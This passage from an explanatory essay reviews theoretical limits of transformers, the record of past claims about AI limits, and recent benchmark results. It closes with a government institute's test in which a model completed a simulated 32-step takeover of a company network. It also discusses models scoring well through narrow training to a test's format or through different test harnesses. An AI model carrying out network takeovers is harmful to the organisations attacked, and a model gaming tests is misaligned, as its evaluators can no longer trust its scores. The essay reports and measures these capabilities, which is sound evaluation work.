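| 1. Swap the first and second cups | B A C D E |
| 2. Put the last cup at the front | E B A C D |
| 3. Swap the second and fourth cups | E C A B D |
| 4. Reverse the first three cups | A C E B D |

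A transformer that has to answer in one pass cannot write down intermediate steps, but it can merge moves. Moves 1 and 2 together always take the cups from positions 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4, in that order. Moves 3 and 4 together take them from positions 3, 4, 1, 2 and 5. The model can work out both pairs at the same time, then merge them into one rearrangement, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which gives A C E B D again. Each round of merging halves the list, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Each round needs a few layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers will run out of them if the list is long enough.

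Some problems have a shortcut: to know whether a lamp is on after a thousand presses of a switch, you only need to count the presses. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why there is probably no such shortcut for tracking five shuffled cups. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, which contains TC0. A shortcut of fixed depth would mean that the two classes are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

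If the model can write out the row after each move, a few layers are enough for a list of moves of any length, because each new row depends only on the previous row and one move. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the problem with and without a chain of thought. Even models with few layers solved it when they used a chain of thought. Without one, the models mostly scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

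How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the input length n:

| Steps before answering | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
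| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can carry out any computation that any computer can. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of this for softmax attention, the kind that real models use. In practice, time and money limit the number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably unaffordable.

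#### Precision and length

The theorems assume that the numbers inside the model have a precision of about log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Real models use a fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits, which makes the one-pass limit stricter. Li and colleagues proved that with fixed precision, one pass cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones. But they also proved that a fixed-precision model can still solve every problem in P with a chain of thought of polynomial length. Raising the precision does not remove the one-pass limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended the TC0 result to precision far beyond practical use.

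The results on chain of thought also rely on a slightly idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches, and they make a small change to how the model rescales its numbers between layers.

The assumption about length matters more, because all these limits apply only once the input is long enough, which can mean very long. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers are enough to handle any problem of the cup type in one pass for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. The maximum length therefore doubles with every four extra layers, so a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers could follow about 16,000 moves, assuming that its modified attention doesn't interfere.

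The same paper shows that a small change to the design removes this limit. If the model repeats a block of its layers more often for longer inputs, with the number of repetitions growing with log n, it can follow a list of cup moves of any length in one pass. Other new designs might still have similar limits. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have them, and developers value parallelism because it makes very large training runs possible.

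### Why a possible solution may never be learned

A proof that a transformer can express a solution shows that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them through many small corrections, each of which has to reduce the error a little.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on 19 tasks and compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do. One task was parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity lies in TC0, but even with strings of only eight digits and 65,536 training examples, the models got just 50 to 59 percent of the training examples right, little better than guessing.

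The likely reason is that changing any single digit changes the answer. A network that uses seven of the eight digits does no better than one that ignores them all, so partial progress doesn't reduce the error, and the corrections made during training have nothing to guide them towards the solution, even though one exists.

More informative training can sometimes supply the missing hints. Altabaa and colleagues' small models failed to learn to tell whether a network of points contained a particular connection until the researchers graded them on every connection, not just the final answer. Li and colleagues also designed the chains of thought on which they trained their models. A model can therefore fail to learn because of its training method even when its architecture is adequate.

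Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. This favours the sceptics, because it means a proof of what transformers can express is a poor guide to what they will learn. But all seven theories describe a single pass through the model. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large commercial models with reasoning switched off, and these reliably solved only tasks that required spotting a single item in a list. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. It still failed to add long binary numbers, although the circuits in a pocket calculator do this easily.

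### Do language models have to make things up?

In everyday use, a hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as any incorrect answer, and assumes that a computable function determines the correct answer to every question. It proves that no computable model can learn every such function, so a model used to solve problems of all kinds will sometimes be wrong.

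In simplified form, the proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

The answers in the proof were invented only to make the models wrong, so the proof gives no error rate for real questions about chemistry or law. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied with a paper titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Their claim is compatible with the proof, because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost nobody will ever ask.

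The proof also doesn't depend on the transformer's structure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it holds for any architecture, learning method or training data, so it covers every successor that runs on a computer. It applies equally well to people, since somebody could invent a set of correct answers that differs from any given expert's. Experts are still useful, and sometimes dangerous, despite their mistakes.

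#### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers errors that users meet in practice. When Kalai and his colleagues asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year. The paper traces such errors to two causes.

The first is pretraining, which produces errors even if the training text contains none. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise it. If the date appears just once in the training text, the model may learn what birthdays look like without learning which one is correct. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

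The second cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Students face the same incentive in exams graded this way.

A different scoring rule removes it. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model that is right with probability p then expects

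p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90 percent sure would gain 0.6.

What the theorems imply depends most on how they treat abstaining. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever the correct answer is something else, even though a model that declines to answer has not made anything up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot. The practical problem is getting a model to abstain at the right times.

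Looking things up helps most with facts such as birthdays. A model connected to a reliable register doesn't have to memorise them, though it can still search badly or misread what it finds. Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies to the model and register together, because the combination is also a computer program. But the register can contain the answers people want.

Checking helps most where recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a model writes a correct program in one attempt out of five, and a set of tests rejects every wrong program. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will include at least one correct program about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). If the tests miss some faults, the remaining errors depend on the tests as well as the model.

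In an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. *Innovation* (2026) notes that by this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. A result about hallucination in this sense applies to original statements as much as to errors, and is little help in judging whether a system can be trusted.

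Kalai and colleagues' analysis of hallucination covers models that reason and search, and it does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction. Replacing the architecture would therefore not solve the problem if developers kept the same training goals and grading methods.

### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

LeCun's 2023 argument is the simplest of the three and uses the same arithmetic as Voss's example of an eight-step task. If each token has probability e of being wrong, and no error can be undone, the probability that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 percent, the probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.7 percent for 500.

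But *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula is accurate only when errors are independent, and a transformer can look back at everything it has written. By the formula, a model with a 1 percent chance of error per token would write a 10,000-token chain of thought without errors less than once in 10^43 attempts. Yet reasoning models regularly reach correct answers after chains of that length. Either the error rate per token is far below 1 percent, or many errors do no harm, or the models recover from them.

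Suppose a model notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they matter. The probability of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e still at 1 percent:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 90 percent | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99 percent | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task, but a tenfold cut in unrepaired errors allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Repeated checks can achieve such cuts. If 1 percent of steps initially contain an error and each check independently catches 90 percent of the remaining errors, six checks per step are enough to complete a million steps without an unrepaired error 99 percent of the time. A task ten times longer requires only one more check per step.

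A system can also recover later. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20 percent chance of returning at each step. Over a long task, it will be on course about 95 percent of the time (0.2/(0.2 + 0.01)), and that share won't keep falling as the task gets longer.

All of this depends on whether the checks are independent. If a model has learned something false, it may miss the same mistake six times. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes errors that vary from one attempt to the next from errors that come from a gap in the model's knowledge and recur every time. Comparing several attempts catches the first kind much better than the second. A compiler, a thermometer or a second person can catch mistakes that the model would never find by rereading its own work.

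Some errors also cannot be undone. For example, a company cannot take back an email that customers have already read. LeCun's formula applies in full to irreversible steps like this unless the system checks before it acts.

More general theory allows a wide range of outcomes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies bounds from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. If the system's average error per step is ε in situations the expert would have produced, its total error over T steps lies between about εT and εT². For 100 steps and an ε of 1 percent, the total is between about one error and 100. It is lowest if errors do not build on one another, and highest if a single mistake leads the system into unfamiliar situations where it gets everything else wrong.

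LeCun's alternative has the same problem, as the tests of V-JEPA 2 showed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a world model's error of ε per step can grow to roughly ε · L^H/(L − 1) after H steps, where L is the factor by which each step enlarges an existing error. If L is 1.1, the error after fifty steps can be more than a thousand times ε. Designers therefore have the system plan only a few steps ahead and then observe the world again, which is also how an LLM with tools keeps its errors from building up.

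### From a bare model to a system with tools

To support the deferral claim, a mathematical argument would have to apply to today's systems, including their tools, but not to some possible successor, and none of these arguments meets both conditions.

The TC0 theorem comes closest, because it describes a limit in kind, provided that the usual conjectures hold. But it applies to a model that answers in one pass, and current systems can write out their steps. They can also avoid most of that writing by using a code interpreter, where the same loop of a few lines can follow ten cup moves or a million. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, tries to calculate the point at which a model should stop reasoning in text and hand the work to a tool. Even if the calculation is right, developers already get around that limit by giving models tools.

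Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to a system with tools, but it applies equally to any system that replaces it. Errors also compound in whole systems, especially in work where feedback comes late and mistakes are permanent, such as a drug trial that takes years. The limit in such work depends on error rates and the quality of the checks, both of which can improve gradually. Finding out how fast they are improving requires measurement.

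Believers in scaling cannot settle the matter with theorems either. A transformer with unlimited steps can compute anything that a computer can, but so can a laptop with unlimited memory, if it has the right program. The hard part is finding that program, and no theorem yet describes which programs training will find in large models. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory that did so would have to cover the training data and method as well as the architecture. There may still be kinds of things that today's systems cannot learn, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

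## How have earlier claims of a limit fared?

Critics have announced limits of AI since the 1960s, and many of their claims are now old enough to check. Whether a claim has held up often depends on how it was worded. A claim about one precisely described machine can stay true even if the conclusion readers drew from it turns out to be false. A claim that gives no date or test can't be shown to be wrong.

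### Before deep learning

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusts the strength of its connections as it processes examples. Transformer recounts that The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert responded to such hopes with a mathematical analysis in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

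The simplest perceptron is a single unit that answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. It cannot learn to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. To do so, its weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

- Both switches off, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on, answer "yes": w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, answer "yes": w₂ > θ
- Both on, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

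Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

Rosenblatt's larger machines put a layer of fixed detectors in front of the weights, each looking at some of the points in a picture. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell an odd number of black points from an even number only if at least one detector looks at every point. These theorems are still true. The book also discussed networks with several trainable layers but proved very little about them. Minsky and Papert reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it. Many readers never separated this judgment from the theorems. In 1986, 17 years after the book appeared, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the judgment was wrong by using backpropagation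 to train networks with hidden layers, which solved the two-switch problem.

While neural networks were out of favour, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that approach. His most famous claim, which is also his least important, was that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He made it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of the time, and he was right about the wording.

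Dreyfus's larger claim, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was that human skill and common sense do not consist of facts and rules that anyone could write down. That claim has held up well. In the 1970s researchers turned doctors' explanations into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing bacterial infections, but the program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades writing common sense down as millions of rules without producing a machine that had it. The systems that now cope with everyday language learned it from examples. Dreyfus's view of neural networks has held up less well. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. LLMs have none of these and generalise far better than the brothers' readers would have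 expected, though still not as people do.

James Lighthill, a mathematician, reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply as a program looks further ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, so looking eight moves ahead means considering 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, sequences. Pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, reduces this at best to about 3 million, but the number still grows exponentially. Lighthill was right about the general problem-solving programs of his day. Programs eventually beat the best chess players by combining pruning with faster hardware and expert knowledge, not by using the general method he had complained was missing.

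The optimists of the period did much worse. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took 40 years, and the theorem took about as long if one counts the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a program proved in 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Hinton made the same mistake on a smaller scale in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

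Someone who trusted Dreyfus and Lighthill in 1973 would have forecast the next twenty years better than someone who trusted Simon. They would have been wrong only if they had extended the critics' verdict on hand-written rules to computers in general.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with larger models, are observations that, like Moore's law, might stop holding. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and said larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

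Marcus's claim about reasoning was poorly timed. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92.0 percent of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 57.1 percent for GPT-3.5. He was more accurate about truthfulness, since much stronger models still state falsehoods with confidence. He has since said that he never predicted an end to all progress. The essay supports this, but he hedged his claim with "perhaps", which makes it consistent with almost any outcome.

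He has also made predictions that are easier to score. In December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he predicted that it would still make unpredictable errors of reasoning, still hallucinate and still not be a general intelligence. All three predictions were correct. Earlier that year he had offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would still fail at least three of five tasks at the end of 2029, among them cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The GPT-4 predictions concerned only one model, so their success is weak evidence of limits in kind. The bet is a better test of such limits, but it is still open.

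### Two tests from Apple

GPT-4 scored 92.0 percent on GSM8K, but OpenAI had put some of the benchmark's practice questions into its training data, so the model might have learned the style of the test more than the arithmetic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple examined this possibility in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 of the questions into templates and producing 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the more than 20 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of 100 new questions to the next.

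Part of the reported variation was noise. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, so scores from 84 to 96 are unremarkable. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in 2025 and found that chance could account for much of the variation.

Chance cannot explain the results of the paper's other experiment, in which the researchers added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Across the test, the weakest models' accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, GPT-4o's by about 32 points, and that of o1-preview, the only full-size reasoning model in the comparison, by 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current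 LLMs are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". But their own figures already suggested that the weakness was a matter of degree, because a new training method had nearly halved the drop. When they lengthened the questions by adding two clauses that did affect the answer, o1-preview still solved about 94 percent.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by many of the same researchers, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks and failed completely at around ten. Close to the point of failure, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer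 ones. Giving them the method in the prompt did not help.

Alex Lawsen raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he had begun as a joke. The longest solutions did not fit into the 64,000 tokens that the models could write. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one.

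The objection about space holds only for tall towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is too many, but ten disks need only about 10,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarba Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments and reported mixed results. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when they were given only solvable puzzles. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

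Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the same puzzle with 20 disks. Their harness gave the model the current position and the rule for choosing a move, and prompted it for one move. It repeated the prompt until one answer led by a set number of votes, then went on to the next position. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. People had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows that the system could execute the steps reliably but doesn't test whether it could plan them.

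Apple's measurements therefore largely hold, apart from those on the impossible puzzles. A 2025 reasoning model did break down when it wrote out every move in a single attempt. The paper's title claimed much more than that, and voting or a few lines of code could overcome the breakdown.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that most tests measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished skill from intelligence. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a fixed task with enough training data, so he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its technical weightings, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

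generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has seen before. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is how much it has practised since. If one student learns to solve a type of puzzle after three examples and another after three million, they end up with the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent.

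Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI-1, around his claim. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on things that small children know, such as objects, counting and symmetry. For years scaling barely raised scores. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a vastly more expensive model, scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public practice set. Chollet nevertheless called the result a genuine breakthrough, and he guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, which he did not regard as mere scaling.

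His claim that larger pretrained models would not solve ARC held for five years and was never clearly refuted. The stronger claim, that systems built on LLMs could not solve it, failed as soon as the training method changed.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and the reasoning models at first had single-digit scores. The best entry in that year's contest, which limits the cost of each puzzle, scored 24 percent at 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) attributes much of the year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. The foundation still thought that AGI would need new ideas. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 percent in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 percent in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize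 2026* (2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85 percent, and that the best scored 91.25 percent.

#### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 percent, so a low score can reflect slow solutions as well as failures. People had solved all 135 games. The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent.

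ARC Prize then analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three systematic reasoning errors that kept both models below 1 percent (The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. The newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect saturation by the end of the year.

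GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, and also 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two figures come from different harnesses:

- The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The reasoning behind each move disappears.
- The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that only the provider can read. It also uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long exchange so that the model can keep working from them.

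The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best score cost $18,817 there, compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
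| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The later Standard figures come from Faisal. The leaderboard does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but the gap between that figure and 81.2 percent suggests that it was an adapter.

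Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same mistake. Within the Standard harness, the score still made a remarkable rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

The adapter's fairness was already in dispute in July, when OpenAI published Sol's 38.3 percent in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet's answer, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was to forbid software that contains knowledge of the test and allow general settings that every customer can use. An earlier experiment shows why the distinction matters. Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had written for one particular game, scored 97.1 percent on that game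 and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter contains no help specific to a game. It lets the model remember what it was thinking a moment ago, as human players could. The Standard score is the better guide for comparing companies, while the adapter score is better for judging what a customer's system can do.

Before launch, ARC Prize staff wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0 percent of levels. It also kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. Under Chollet's formula, these action counts settle only part of the question, because they measure experience within the game and leave out any practice the model had in training.

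### FrontierMath

Mathematicians have misjudged AI too. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had seen some of the hardest, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems meant to be even harder. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of them.

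Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

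The figures of 5 and 97.6 percent are not quite comparable, because a model cannot get credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had its full share of faulty problems and nobody could score on any of them, a model that scored 5 percent on the whole set would have solved under 9 percent of the sound problems. A more serious reservation is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and owns many of its problems, although Epoch kept some back for its own tests.

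### Passing the test without having the ability

Defenders of a limit can answer that a model may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. This doesn't help a critic who said that no transformer could pass, because a pass refutes that claim whatever the test measures. It helps more if the critic said that only a general intelligence could pass, since the test may just have been easier to beat than the critic thought. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI.

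ARC results are good evidence that narrow systems can do well on a test of general ability. In the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, which was on a different set of puzzles. Nobody would call the network intelligent. In 2025, the company Poetiq obtained high scores by having GPT-5.2 write, run and repair a program for each puzzle. One observer objected that the method might not transfer to anything else, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

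Training aimed at a type of test can have a similar effect. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Ning thinks this fits training on data from the genre. One private test is weak evidence, and Witness cannot show what Anthropic trained on, but the pattern is what one would expect if part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 were narrow.

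The gap is widest in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. OpenAI's figures support him. In October 2026, when Astra was scoring nearly 100 percent on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, the company estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight (OpenAI's *Research acceleration*). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code to run finished models. In March the figures for the two lengths of task had been 23 and 13 percent. Benchmarks thus exaggerate how well systems do real work, but the systems have also been improving at work that no benchmark designer selected.

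The ability seems to carry over further in mathematics. Faisal says there are new proofs of open problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, which had no existing solutions to learn from.

### A biased sample of failures

People remember sceptics who were wrong, such as the one who lost to a chess program, and forget those who were right, such as the one who said in 2022 that hallucination would persist. Test designers add to this bias by looking for tasks just beyond current models, which are the tasks models are most likely to master next. A task that stays out of reach for decades makes a poor benchmark and gets little attention. There is also a bias against optimists, whose mistakes are just as memorable. In 2019, for example, Musk promised a million robotaxis within about a year.

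Collecting claims before anybody knows how they will turn out avoids this problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, came close to doing this. It asked the public for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which would be strong evidence against scaling, and awarded prizes to 11. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake in a well-known quotation, and larger models tended to correct the mistake. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance on six of the tasks fell at first but improved at the largest size, while on four the largest models still did worse.

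This record is much less one-sided than the famous anecdotes suggest. About half of the apparent limits reversed with scale alone, and about a third did not, at least over the range tested. Wei and colleagues found that an example in the prompt or a chain of thought helped with some of the rest. But the eleven tasks all came from one contest, which selected tasks where models of the time were behaving oddly, so they cannot show how often claimed limits fail in general.

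### The next claimed limit

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test invention, the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones, and the first scores may well be close to zero. Judging by the record, a forecaster should learn very little from such scores, because the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were just as low.

Later scores are more informative, especially if they stay flat through a change of training method. Most of the recent claims failed when the training method changed. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, scaling raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by five points, and reasoning training then raised it by more than 70. Critics who said that pretraining alone would not be enough have a respectable record, but the further conclusion some of them drew, that developers would have to replace the transformer, has fared poorly so far, at least on tests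 that a computer can mark.

That qualification matters for ARC-AGI-4, because developers can generate practice tasks in bulk only where a program can grade the results. If good inventions are hard to grade, how quickly AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how long they will take to beat the next test. But if ARC Prize finds a way to grade inventions automatically, developers will be able to use the same method to train their systems.

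## Which feared harms have appeared without a new architecture?

The deferral claim is true only if the large dangers are beyond the limit of today's systems. Observers can check this without settling what a transformer could ever learn. For each feared harm, they can ask which ability it requires, whether present systems have it, and what is still missing. Most of the models in these cases are closed, so outsiders can only presume that they use current architectures.

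### Cyberattack

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to find weaknesses and carry out dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can do this. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

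The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never took over the network. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took it over three times. A gradual increase in ability can make this harm appear suddenly, because an attacker who stops halfway does not control the network.

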